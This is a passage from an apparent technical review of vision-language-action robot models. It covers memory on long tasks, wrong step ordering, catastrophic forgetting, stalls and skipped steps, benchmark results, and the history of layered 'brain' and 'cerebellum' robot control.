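Memory added about 43 percentage points when the planner could point and only 5 when it could only use words. More detailed wording, such as "container 2 of 3, counting from left", barely helped, with a score of 24.6%, apparently because the motor policy was bad at following such directions. Testing only the words-only version could have made the planner's memory look nearly useless, when the problem was passing the information to the motor policy. Most of the gain from memory came from written facts and earlier subgoals. The planner scored 56.9% with those alone and 28.1% with keyframes alone.

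The memory also has to be accurate. If a robot tries to press a button and misses, a planner that records "pressed the button" will get every later step wrong. *ReflexMem* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to compare images from before and after each step, and updates the memory only when the network confirms that the step worked. With π0.5 making all the movements on RoboMME, this system succeeded in 80.9% of episodes. When it instead assumed that each step was complete after the usual amount of time, success fell to 47.0%. MEM's plain list of instructions had much the same problem, because it recorded what the robot had tried to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

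A slow planner can also miss events entirely. Zhong and colleagues had a robot scoop beans as many times as a lamp blinked, with each blink lasting about 0.3 seconds. When they replayed 89 demonstrations, even an ideal detector that checked the lamp every half second recovered the right count only 29% of the time, and one that checked once a second only 8.6%. Their own system, which checks every frame with simple image-processing programs, succeeded in all 30 trials, while MemER succeeded 40% of the time. However, a coding agent has to set up these programs for each task, so the lamp's relevance must be known in advance.

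### Do robots need a separate planner to remember?

Yin and colleagues put the memory back inside one model, SimpleMemVLA, which receives up to a minute of video and writes a sentence describing the current subtask. The action head receives the model's internal features for that sentence, but not the video. The system scored 88.3% on RoboMME. It appears to use its memory as intended, since blanking out the video of one completed pick made it count one fewer and do an extra pick.

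Yin and colleagues also tested three more compact kinds of memory with the same model and training data. Retrieving eight past frames gave 31.5%, compressing the history into 64 tokens gave 22.6%, and a recurrent state gave 20.6%. They argue that any system that selects what to keep before it is clear what will be needed must lose something important. This is true in principle, but later results suggest that the versions they tested were weak examples. *ECoMEM* (2026) feeds short structured records of past events directly into a VLA, and *T²Mem* (2026) uses a learned memory that keeps updating as the robot works. Both discard most of what the cameras record, yet do much better than the three compact versions.

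Hu and colleagues collected RoboMME scores published up to November 9, 2026. The table combines some of these with results from Zhong and colleagues, who published later that month.

| System | Where the memory is | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| *T²Mem* | Learned memory in the policy | 56.8% |
| AgentMem, from Hu and colleagues | Planner only | 70.1% |
| ReflexMem, from Zhong and colleagues, π0.5 making all movements | Outside the policy | 80.9% |
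| *ECoMEM* | Records fed into the VLA | 82.4% |
| SimpleMemVLA, from Yin and colleagues | Video inside one model | 88.3% |
| ReflexMem with added movement routines | Outside the policy | 92.9% |

The routines in the last row are short programs that took over most or all of the movement on five tasks, so that score doesn't measure memory alone. Hu and colleagues also list five systems that use GPT-6 Astra, with averages from 79.1% to 99.4%. The top system relied on an oracle planner, so its score is most comparable to the 90.5% that people scored under flawless execution. Another system averaged 92.1% and took 18.3 seconds per call to the model.

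Memory can evidently work well on either side of the split between planning and motor control. The systems in the table differ in their base models, training data and computing power, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of which side is better. But their results show that visual memory's 12-point lead over a trained planner in the original RoboMME experiment reflected the particular designs tested.

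### Longer histories and ordinary chores

RoboMME starts each episode with no earlier experience in memory, whereas a household robot would accumulate days of irrelevant experience. *RoboMME-Interference* (Rathi, 2026) inserted unrelated sessions into nine of the tasks, between the demonstration the robot needed and the moment it had to act. The best visual memory variant scored 45.3% with no unrelated sessions and 19.3% with seven, about the same as with no history. This variant samples 32 frames evenly from its whole history, so as the history grows, fewer of those frames show anything useful. The planner that gives coordinates fell less, from 34.2% to 26.0%.

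Storing more frames may not solve the problem. In tests for *MotionMEM* (2026), doubling the space for past frames in a simpler form of visual memory raised the RoboMME average only from 30.8% to 32.2%. Rathi had more success with a search step that finds the past session most similar to the current view and passes along only that session. The score stayed at around 44% however many sessions he added. The search was fairly easy here because the demonstration looked like the scene in front of the robot. A search based on appearance might miss the moment when someone said the blue plate belongs to the neighbors.

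These benchmarks contain only tasks that require memory, so they can't show how often a lack of memory causes failures in ordinary housework. On LIBERO, where the current images are usually enough, SimpleMemVLA scored 97.5%, no better than the best memoryless models. A Google DeepMind study of layered systems also found that giving the planner its history made little difference. Robots also stall or make mistakes for reasons unrelated to memory. When Yin and colleagues tried SimpleMemVLA on a real robot, it covered colored blocks and then uncovered them in the right order in 35 of 60 trials. Most of the failures appeared to come from bad grasps, and even after a missed grasp, the model could still identify which cover hid which block.

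## Why do these models choose the wrong next step?

A robot can also choose the wrong step when its cameras show everything it needs. Suppose the cupboard is open, the rice is inside and the soup is still on the counter. The robot needs no memory to know that the soup goes in before the door closes, but a VLA may still close the door first. Researchers have proposed three causes: the training data consist mostly of short clips with direct commands, learning to control a robot makes the VLM lose some of what it knew, and a policy's skills become tied to the order in which it learned them.

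### Planning with everything in view

The RoboCerebra benchmark includes a setting called Ideal, in which nothing moves unexpectedly and the robot can see everything it needs. Han and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open VLA from 2024, on single steps, then ran it either alone or with something else supplying the steps. The scores are the share of required changes the robot made.

| What supplies the steps | Ideal setting | Average of all six settings |
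|---|---|---|
| Nothing (OpenVLA alone) | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o without images | 20.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o with images | 21.9% | 16.0% |
| The correct plan | 31.2% | 25.2% |

In the Ideal setting, the correct plan raised the score from 7.8% to 31.2%, so not having the right steps hurt the score even when memory wasn't an issue. Poor execution hurt it more, since the robot still failed to make over two-thirds of the changes with a correct plan. The benchmark also made planning easier by fixing when the robot moved on to its next step, so the planners didn't have to determine when a step was finished.

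GPT-4o's plans exactly matched the human-written ones 68% of the time with images and 61% without. Most of these chores evidently have a common-sense order that a language model can infer from the instruction alone.

Han and colleagues also tested reflection, the ability to tell whether a step is complete. GPT-4o answered only 33% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, which is worse than random guessing. Fine-tuning a smaller VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, on videos of finished and unfinished steps raised its accuracy from 48% to 67%. But its share of correct plans fell from 45% to 30%, and the robot did slightly worse overall. In the memory tests, GPT-4o found the hidden object in 80% of searches, but then identified the object and chose a suitable plan only 30% of the time.

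GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models plan. Systems that use GPT-6 Astra score high on RoboMME, which suggests that planners have improved a lot since then.

### Short clips and direct commands

OpenVLA was fine-tuned on single steps in that test, so its fine-tuning data contained nothing like a description of a whole task. Many VLAs have this problem to some degree. π0's labels, for example, each cover two seconds. The wording of instructions also varies little between recordings. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA datasets have unique wording.

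Repetition also makes it easy for a policy to ignore the instruction. If each scene in the training data always comes with the same instruction, then the images already determine what the robot should do, and on all the training examples

p(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o)

When a policy can learn a whole routine from the images alone, it can fit the training data just as well without using the language instruction ℓ. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that this could easily happen with a goal such as cleaning a kitchen counter.

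Suppose the policy in the counter task has learned from clips lasting a few seconds each, with labels such as "pick up the can", "put the can in the cupboard" and "close the cupboard". Someone then tells the robot, "Put the groceries away, then wash up." No clip has that label, so the policy mostly does what demonstrators did in scenes that looked similar, which could be the wrong next step.

At the start, the cupboard is closed and the rice and soup are on the counter. Most training clips that begin with a bag on a counter show the robot picking it up, so the robot may pick up the rice first and end up holding it in front of a closed door. If a person then opens the door and the robot puts the rice in, the cameras show an open cupboard with food inside, which is how the "close the cupboard" clips begin. The robot then closes the door while the soup is still on the counter.

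Closing the door was the right action in every clip that showed it. Only a longer recording would show that closing it too early means having to open it again for the soup. "Wash up" is harder still, because it leaves out the plate, the tap and the rack, and no clip pairs the phrase with washing both sides.

### What a VLM loses when it learns to move

A good VLM could probably identify the next step from an image of the open cupboard and the can of soup. But fine-tuning it on robot data can destroy this ability, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

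Training repeatedly changes the model's weights θ according to

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is a small step size and L is the error in the predicted actions. Nothing in L measures how well the model answers questions. An update that makes the actions slightly more accurate therefore counts as an improvement, even if it ruins the model's text. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, attribute the damage to the mismatch between robot data and the web data that the VLM learned from.

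A new action head can make this worse. It starts with random weights, so its early errors come mostly from its own lack of training, but the updates that correct them also change the VLM.

The measured losses are large. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared PaliGemma with two VLAs built from it. The comparison used VQAv2, a test of everyday questions about photographs, along with spatial questions about a robot's surroundings and short simulated tasks from LIBERO.

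| Model | VQAv2 | Spatial questions | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 21.7% | 0% |
| π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens | 9.9% | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 0% | 90.0% |
| π0.5 merged with PaliGemma | 48.7% | 17.3% | 88.1% |

*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper fall. After robot training, the VLM Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. A model that couldn't see the pictures would still get about half the answers right by guessing. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, so the score doesn't prove that it could no longer recognize the objects. Similarly, Aissi and colleagues found that π0.5's captions still contained relevant words such as "kitchen pan" but no longer formed coherent descriptions.

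*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compares OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built from and reports that OpenVLA lost knowledge in nearly every category, most of all about traffic signs, arrows and other symbols. It retained knowledge of colors, probably because robot data often require it.

The last row of the table shows that a model can have both abilities. Aissi and colleagues subtracted PaliGemma's weights from π0.5's and split the difference in each layer into separate components. They then learned how much of each component to keep:

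θ_merged = θ_VLM + Σₖ αₖσₖuₖvₖᵀ

Each σₖuₖvₖᵀ is one component of the change that robot training made to the weights, and αₖ sets how much of it to keep, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The choice of components matters, because averaging the weights of PaliGemma and π0-FAST produced a model that failed every robot task.

The merged model answered questions far better than π0.5 but was no better at the robot tasks. Those tasks are short and familiar, so they may not need the restored knowledge. Even so, the result suggests that a poor VQAv2 score may not explain why a robot closes a cupboard too early.

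Hancock and colleagues provide better evidence that retained knowledge helps a robot. They wrote movements as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", so that the robot data would look more like the VLM's original training data. They could then train the VLM with only small changes to its weights, and it kept over 85% of its original performance on question-answering tests. On a real robot, the trained model could follow instructions in several languages and do new tasks that required general knowledge. However, it controlled only the gripper's position, not its rotation, and relied on a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide when to move on to the next subtask.

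### Protecting the VLM inside one model

The simplest way to protect the VLM would be to freeze it and train only the action head. This fails because the VLM's features were not trained for robot control. When Driess and colleagues tried it on a task that involved putting items in a drawer, the robot scored 0%.

Their alternative, knowledge insulation, lets the action head use the VLM's features but stops the action head's corrections from changing the VLM. The VLM learns about movement separately, by predicting actions as tokens, and also trains on ordinary images and text. The two parts train together on the combined loss

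L = L_tokens + α L_flow

where L_tokens is the error in predicted text and action tokens, L_flow is the action head's flow-matching error, and α sets the balance between them. With the barrier in place, L_flow changes only the action head, so the two errors no longer compete over the same weights and α can simply be 1. On the robot, the action head produces the movements and the action tokens aren't needed.

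In Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), a robot using a model without insulation was told to put a spoon in the dish container but picked up a piece of trash instead. The insulated model followed the instruction. Insulation also sped up training. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance, though each step takes about 20% more computation with insulation.

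The barrier does not account for all of the improvement in instruction following, because models that trained on general image and text data could follow instructions well without it. Driess and colleagues say that language following is "still far from perfect", probably because the training data still let the model ignore some instructions. The barrier also made little difference on LIBERO's longer tasks, where the model with it scored 85.8% and π0 scored 85.2%. The model that scored 8.2% on VQAv2, π0.5, had also trained on general data.

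Yu and colleagues had even less success with mixed data, as the VLM's abilities still declined sharply when they trained it on equal amounts of robot data and general question answering. Their system, TwinBrainVLA, starts with two identical copies of a VLM. One stays frozen and the other learns to control the robot. At every layer, the trained copy can use the frozen copy's features as well as its own, but nothing passes the other way. They call the copies the left and right brain, but neither is a planner that assigns subtasks.

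On four short simulated tasks, TwinBrainVLA averaged 64.5%, compared with 55.2% for the same design without the frozen copy. Extra size probably doesn't explain the gain, since a single VLM with twice as many parameters scored only 56.3%. Training the copy instead of freezing it reduced the score to 58.8%.

The gain barely extended to a longer task. The real robot, trained to put one red block in a box, had to put all the blocks in. TwinBrainVLA succeeded in 3 of 30 trials, π0.5 in 2, and the version without the frozen copy in none. Poor planning may not explain these low success rates, though. With a single block of an unfamiliar color, π0.5 succeeded in only 13 of 30 trials. If the longer task involved three such blocks, π0.5 would complete it about 8% of the time at that rate, even if it always chose the right next step.

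### Known skills in a new order

A robot may be able to perform every skill in a task and still fail when the order changes. Ten interchangeable steps can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so nobody can demonstrate them all. The robot has to recombine the skills it has learned, which is called compositional generalization.

In *LiLo-VLA*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on six LIBERO-Long tasks with added distracting objects. They fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that each followed one fixed order of steps. When asked for that order, π0.5 succeeded in 83% of 60 runs. When asked for a different order, it failed all 60 runs, often carrying out the old order instead.

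The experiment's design makes this result less surprising. Each scene had appeared in training with only one order of steps, so π0.5 could learn the task without using the instruction. A run also counted as a success only if the steps came in the requested order, so a robot that put everything in the right place but followed the old order would get no credit, even though the order might not matter to a user.

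Yang and colleagues then built three longer tasks of 9, 10 and 16 steps. This time they trained π0.5 on the individual skills and gave it one subtask at a time. It failed all 90 runs and averaged 0.3% progress. Poor planning can't explain this, because the researchers supplied the order of the subtasks. They think π0.5 failed because the layout of the scene changed as the task went on.

LiLo-VLA deals with this by using a conventional motion planner to move the gripper close to the right object before each skill. A VLA then takes over, using only images from a wrist camera, with other objects blacked out. LiLo-VLA completed 85% of runs with skills in new orders and 44% of runs on the longer tasks. But it received the correct plan and the exact position of every object from the simulator, so these scores show that a robot can recombine skills but don't test whether it can work out their order.

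*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that VLAs faced with new combinations often fail to find the right target but can still handle it once they are close. Guidance toward the target raised success by up to 57 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real robot.

In a fast-food test in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), models learned to pack a burger followed by one of two other items. When an order contained only the two other items, the models tended to reach for the burger, because every demonstration had started that way. *AC-VLA* (2026) similarly proposes that a policy connects the description of a whole task with one particular movement instead of learning what each part of the description means.

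More varied training helps but may not be enough. In *MA-VLA* (2026), three robot arms stacked colored cubes with 48% success in the order they had learned and 0% in new orders. Training on smaller actions raised success in the learned order to 58%, but success in new orders stayed at 0%. It reached 15.3% only after the researchers also shuffled the arms and hid some camera views during training.

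Most of the models named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, but *VLA-GAUGE* (October 2026) still finds the same weakness. It compares 12 VLAs on six abilities without training them on the test tasks. Under unfamiliar conditions, the models scored lowest on combining skills, with an average of 2.8%. *VLA-GAUGE* suggests that this is because too few training examples combine skills or use long or indirect instructions.

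The fine-tuning method also seems to matter. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations of individual skills to train three VLAs to follow instructions for combinations they had never seen. In two simulated benchmarks, the models then succeeded more often on new combinations and still had high success rates on the old ones.

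## Why do robots stall or leave out steps they know how to do?

Suppose the robot in the counter task has washed both sides of the plate but keeps holding it under the tap. It may not know how to stand a plate in a rack, or it may do so whenever someone says "put the plate in the rack" but not when given the instruction for the whole task. A robot can also treat an unfinished step as done. For example, it may push the cupboard door and go on to the plate even though the door has swung open again.

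A robot that lacks a skill needs better motor training, one that has the skill but doesn't use it may only need a different instruction, and one that moves on too early needs a way to check its work. A video of a motionless robot can't show whether the skill is missing or unused, but researchers can test this by changing only the instruction and keeping the robot and scene the same.

### Changing only the instruction

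*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, the world action model OpenWAM and the VLA Xiaomi-Robotics-1, in RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. On single-step tasks such as opening a cabinet, OpenWAM succeeded in 79.2% of episodes and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in 86.2%. On 18 longer tasks, such as putting a croissant in a pan and then turning on the burner, OpenWAM succeeded in 47.4%.

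That drop could occur simply because each added step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeded independently 79.2% of the time, a policy would complete about 63% of two-step tasks and 50% of three-step tasks. The stalls themselves provide better evidence. The team defined a stall as 320 control steps, or about 16 seconds of simulated time, in which no subgoal changes status. They saved 500 stalled states from failed runs on 15 tasks, restored the simulator to each one, and let the same policy continue six times under each instruction they wanted to compare.

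Under the original task instruction, 97% of continuations made no further progress within another 320 steps. Replacing that instruction with the correct next step, which a program read from the simulator, raised the share of continuations that completed the next subgoal 4.6-fold (4.2-fold for OpenWAM and 6.4-fold for Xiaomi-Robotics-1). Success on the whole task within 640 steps rose 2.3-fold. Among runs that had stalled before completing any subgoal, subgoal completion rose 6.3-fold. Those robots had no completed subgoals to forget, so their stalls differ from those caused by a lack of memory.

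A stall can last because a memoryless policy that holds the robot still keeps receiving the same images. Only a new instruction can then change what the policy is likely to do next, so any new wording might get the robot moving, whether or not it names the right step.

Tao and colleagues tested whether any change to the instruction would help, using 228 of the stalled states. Paraphrasing the task instruction raised subgoal completion by only 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Naming the correct next step raised it 9.4 points more than paraphrasing did. Naming a wrong step made the robots less likely to complete the whole task than if the instruction was left unchanged. The robots therefore benefited from the content of the new instruction, not just from the change in wording.

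### Most stalls remain

The multiples make the effect sound larger than it is. The 4.6-fold rise in subgoal completion was a gain of 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% to about 13%. Even when the instruction named the correct subgoal, roughly 87% of continuations did not complete it within 320 steps. Some only needed longer, since the gap in completion between the two instructions kept growing up to 640 steps. But the paper's claim that one instruction "resolves" the stall is too strong.

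One possible reason is that the single-step success rates were measured from ordinary starting positions. A stalled robot may have its arm wedged against a cupboard, or may have pushed the object out of reach, which could prevent it from performing a skill it can usually do. The new instruction may also have no effect on the policy's actions. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Difficult scenes are also probably overrepresented, because every stalled state came from a failed run.

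In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 193 of the 893 runs that the same VLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, failed on the same benchmark. They labeled the earliest visible error in each, then weighted the results to represent all 893.

| Earliest visible error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Physical failure on a task the policy had completed in other trials | 38% |
| Wrong object, appliance or control | 24% |
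| Skipped, unfinished or repeated step | 19% |
| Physical failure on a task the policy had never completed | 15% |
| Ran out of time or broke a rule of the task | 4% |

Only 15% of the failures seem to come from a skill the robot lacks entirely. The largest group involves skills that work on some attempts but not others, such as putting a pitcher in a cabinet without tipping it over, so whether a robot "has" a skill is a matter of degree. The labels are fairly consistent, since a second pass gave the same result in 38 of 44 cases, but they don't count errors that came later in a run.

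*Failing Forward* (2026) classified 96 of 424 failed attempts (22.6%) as "no action attempted" and most of the 424 as grasp failures. The labels came from video, so they can't show that the robot could have done the step.

*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of pick-and-place tasks with 1 to 10 subgoals, also found that progress tends to stop early. In half of the failed episodes, the robot completed no subgoal after the first 28% of the time allowed. The robots often spent the remaining time moving aimlessly or trying to reach the target. A planner that names the target correctly would not fix this. The learned policy still finished only 29.6% of tasks when *LADDER* gave it the correct subgoals and a perfect signal for when each was complete.

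### How a step gets left out

In one of the runs that Shen and colleagues reviewed, the robot had to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and stir them. It put in one piece and began stirring while the other was still on the counter. In another run, it had to heat bread and a kebab, but it shut the toaster oven with only the bread inside. Skipping a step can also make later steps impossible. Larchenko and colleagues describe robots that skip opening the fridge and then can't open it because both hands are full.

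Demonstrations seldom teach a robot to notice such a mistake. A person recording the counter task normally closes the cupboard before turning to the sink. If the robot turns to the sink with the door open, the most similar recordings show someone washing a plate, and few or none show someone going back to the cupboard. Adding recordings of recoveries can help. When Larchenko and colleagues added scripted recoveries for turning on a radio, success rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. On a coffee-station task, human corrections raised the progress score from 0.267 to 0.367, though the increase could be due to chance. The team had no efficient way to collect recoveries and corrections for all 100 tasks.

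A robot can learn from demonstrations to stop too soon. The operators who recorded the BEHAVIOR demonstrations often kept recording after the task was complete. Larchenko and colleagues traced a substantial share of their 2025 ordering errors to these extra frames, which often led the policy to stop before it had finished. Cutting the frames from the 2026 training data may therefore explain part of that year's fall in ordering errors, along with the new stage labels.

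A policy without memory may also skip ahead to the plate because a closed cupboard looks the same before and after the groceries go in. A policy with memory may instead learn to judge its progress by how much time has passed. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026), researchers paused robots during tasks that required the robots to decide when to stop. Pauses of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds were enough to make a policy with memory overestimate its progress and stop early. Many short random pauses did nearly as much harm as two long ones. When the researchers hid the short pauses from the policy's memory, its success rate did not fall.

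A robot can track its progress correctly and still fail to act on it. When boxing up books, a robot running the 2026 policy from Larchenko and colleagues sometimes reached for the books before it had positioned the box, even though its stage tracker had correctly identified the current stage.

Finally, an end-to-end VLA usually has no way to check that one step is complete before starting the next. Adding a planner doesn't necessarily provide one. In *LADDER*, planners that moved on without checking abandoned between 32.6% and 43.4% of all subgoals before the robot had completed them, and never returned to them. With a VLM checking each step, this fell to 3.4%. But when the method for deciding that an attempt had ended was kept the same, checking raised the success rate only from 21.7% to 25.0%. Instead of skipping a difficult step, robots often kept retrying it until time ran out.

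No published study appears to count the steps an end-to-end VLA omits separately from its other errors. *LADDER* comes closest, but it counts steps that a planner abandoned. The 19% that Shen and colleagues report includes repeated steps as well as omitted ones. *APT* (2026) combines choosing the wrong subtask with switching at the wrong time, and together these account for 12 of π0.5's 20 failures in the paper's test of chained tasks.

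### How strict should a check be?

A check for whether a subtask is finished can leave the robot stuck on that subtask or make it move on too early. The VLA in *SeqVLA* (2025) outputs, along with each action chunk, the probability that it should continue its current subtask. The robot moves on when this probability falls below 0.2. With the threshold at 0.1, it rarely moved on. With a higher threshold, small changes in the reading on a scale could make it stop too early.

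General-purpose VLMs have the same difficulty. In *LADDER*'s tests on still images, Gemini 3.7 Flash recognized 96.6% of unfinished subgoals but only 59.4% of finished ones. GPT-6 Astra recognized 86.4% of unfinished subgoals and 71.1% of finished ones. Suppose a robot completes a step in 80 of 100 attempts. At those rates, Gemini would pass fewer than one unfinished step as finished but cause about 32 needless repeats. GPT-6 Astra would pass nearly three and cause about 23. Closing a door twice may only waste time, but adding salt twice would spoil the meal.

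### HELM's three gaps

*HELM* (Zeng, Ding et al., 2026) attributes failures on long tasks to gaps in memory, verification and recovery. In a memory failure, the robot contradicts something it did earlier, for example by trying to put away a mug that is already in the cabinet. In a verification failure, it carries out an impossible or wrong action because nothing checked the action first. In a recovery failure, it continues after a mistake without correcting it, and the mistake causes others.

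In one study, all 83 failures from 200 runs of OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long were labeled by type: 41% were memory failures, 33% verification failures and 26% recovery failures. The study also reports that 18% of the failed runs had more than one label. If so, the three shares should add up to at least 118%, but they add up to exactly 100%, so they are at best a rough guide to how common each type is.

HELM divides the task into subgoals at the start and adds a component for each gap. It stores past images with notes on which subgoals are complete, and retrieves the three entries most similar to the current view. A small network uses the current image, the proposed action and the most similar entry to predict whether the action will lead to failure within five steps. If failure looks likely, a controller returns the robot to an earlier state and the policy tries again, up to three times.

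| System on LIBERO-Long | Success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA with 8 past observations | 58.4% |
| OpenVLA with 32 past observations | 63.8% |
| OpenVLA with 64 past observations | 65.1% |
| OpenVLA told exactly which subgoals are complete | 72.4% |
| HELM without memory or action checks | 62.4% |
| HELM without memory | 70.3% |
| HELM without action checks | 73.1% |
| HELM without returning to earlier states | 75.2% |
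| Full HELM | 81.5% |
| HELM with a perfect list of subgoals | 84.2% |

Longer context alone added at most 6.7 points, while an accurate record of completed subgoals added 14. A longer history may still help if the model is trained to use it. Zeng and colleagues ran OpenVLA without fine-tuning it, so it was apparently never trained to use the extra observations. SimpleMemVLA was trained to use its video history, and used it well.

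Planning accounts for little of HELM's gain. A perfect list of subgoals added only 2.7 points. Without memory or action checks, HELM still divided tasks into subgoals and could retry them, but scored just 4 points above OpenVLA alone.

The results warrant some caution. HELM's scores on individual tasks average 56.8% for OpenVLA and 79.6% for HELM, while its main results give 58.4% and 81.5%, although the gap is nearly the same. The experiments were all in simulation, with older models and fairly short tasks. Zeng and colleagues count five or six subgoals per task in LIBERO-Long, whereas *LADDER* counts an average of 1.6 object placements.

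### A planner, a checker or better data?

These results are better evidence for missing checks and unsuitable training data than for a missing planner. Current VLMs are best at working out the steps. In *LADDER*'s tests, the best models produced exactly the right plan 93.1% of the time, but the best score for tracking the state of the scene was 70.8%. *VoLo* (2026) reports that none of four VLMs made more than nine planning errors in 90 episodes, and it identifies monitoring for completion and failure as the next thing to improve.

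The language coach in CoachSI also had little planning to do, and mostly had to recognize how far the robot had got. The coach was an off-the-shelf VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, given camera images and a written list of the task's steps. Before each action chunk, it picked the first unfinished step, or kept the original instruction if every step was done. On 261 stalled states, it achieved 91% of the gain from always naming the correct step.

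But keeping the coach in charge for whole episodes lowered OpenWAM's success rate from 47.4% to 41.9%. With the coach, OpenWAM completed 28.7% of the episodes it had failed alone, which implies that it failed about 43% of those it had completed alone. Some of these changes would happen on any second attempt. When Shen and colleagues repeated the same instruction to Xiaomi-Robotics-1 every eight seconds, it completed 17 of its 85 earlier failures and failed 19 of its 115 earlier successes, or about 17%. OpenWAM's 43% is much higher, although the two policies differ.

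Intervening only when something goes wrong seems to work better. Shen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra watch the robot and change the instruction only if progress stopped or the robot went for the wrong object. Success rose from 57.5% to 70.5%, and the robot still succeeded in 104 of the 115 runs where it had succeeded before. GPT-6 Astra could also move the arm itself, and did so in 15 of the 37 newly successful runs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of changing instructions. It also corrected 22 of 40 physical failures on tasks the policy could sometimes do, about the same rate as for errors of order or progress (5 of 9). Success with a VLM in charge therefore doesn't prove that the original problem was choosing the next step.

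The best evidence that training data matter comes from Tao and colleagues' next experiment. They fine-tuned OpenWAM on its own successful coached runs, replacing the coach's step-by-step instructions with the original task instruction, and then removed the coach. For comparison, they trained other versions on the same amount of task data from other sources. They tested every version on 1,080 episodes in new kitchens.

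| Source of the added task data | Success without a coach |
|---|---|
| None (original OpenWAM) | 47.4% |
| More human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The policy's own successes | 51.9% |
| Coached runs that kept the coach's instructions | 51.7% |
| Coached runs with the task instruction, coach using images | 56.8% |
| Coached runs with the task instruction, coach using simulator data | 59.3% |

OpenWAM had already trained on demonstrations of multi-step tasks, and adding more demonstrations barely helped. It seems to have lacked examples of its own movements leading to success in situations where it normally failed. About a third of the coached successes began in such situations. The wording of the instructions also mattered, since most of the gain disappeared when the runs kept the coach's instructions.

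The team froze the part of OpenWAM that generates actions and trained only the part that predicts upcoming video. They conclude that the policy already had the skills and learned only what should happen next. This is plausible, but the action part uses features from the video part, so the movements may also have improved. After the training, the robot got started sooner, completing a subgoal within 320 steps in 41.5% of episodes, up from 23.9%.

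On familiar tasks, a single policy can learn to take steps it used to miss, even without a separate planner. The test used new kitchens but the same 18 tasks the team had coached, so the robot might still need a planner to choose its next step on an unfamiliar chore.

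## How does a brain-and-cerebellum architecture work?

A layered system has a planner that chooses subtasks, a motor policy that carries them out and, on many humanoids, a whole-body controller that handles balance. Chinese policy documents and robotics companies call these parts the "brain" and the "cerebellum", though their usage differs on which part is the cerebellum. Roboticists have divided controllers roughly this way for more than fifty years.

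### From Shakey to SayCan

Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972, was an early example of the sense-plan-act design. It moved between rooms and pushed blocks. Shakey built a symbolic model of the rooms from camera images, used a program called STRIPS to search for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and then carried out the sequence. It could check whether its actions had worked and make a new plan. But planning was slow, and the model was accurate enough only in very simple rooms.

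In 1986, Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed a different kind of layered control, in which each layer connects the sensors to the motors and produces a complete behavior. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a higher one makes it explore. A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower one keeps working if the higher one fails. Today's systems also have a fast lower layer that reacts without waiting for a new plan. But their motor policies need an instruction to do anything useful, so in that respect they are closer to Shakey.

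Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described subtasks mathematically in 1999 with the options framework. An option has three parts: the set of states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions, and a function β(s) that gives the probability of stopping in state s. The option "open the cupboard" could start whenever the door is closed and within reach, and stop once the door is open. The robot can then choose among options much as it would among single movements.

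*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework to describe current layered systems. Its version keeps the policy and the stopping rule but has no explicit rule for when a subtask can start, so the planner must infer that the soup can't go into a closed cupboard.

SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, chose each step using two scores. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a second model estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the current state. The robot used the skill with the highest product of the two scores. Suppose the cupboard is closed, and the language model gives "put the soup in the cupboard" 0.6 and "open the cupboard" 0.3. If their chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot opens the cupboard first. SayCan chose from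 a fixed list of skills, but many newer planners write their own instructions, which the motor policy may not be able to carry out.

### Two meanings of "cerebellum"

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology used the words "brain" and "cerebellum" in a notice dated August 28, 2023, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), which invited companies and research institutes to take on 19 tasks in humanoid robotics. One was to develop a "brain" based on large AI models, for perception, behavior and interaction with people, and a "cerebellum" to control movement. The ministry wanted the result to handle at least 100 types of task by 2025. Companies may have used the words earlier.

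The ministry repeated these terms that November in its guidance on humanoid robots, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见* (2023). Ma (2023) gives the English wording as "brain, cerebellum, and limbs" in *China aims to build innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025*. In the guidance, the cerebellum handles difficult ground and whole-body coordination, while the brain includes end-to-end models that combine perception, decisions and control. A VLA that runs a whole task by itself would therefore count as a brain.

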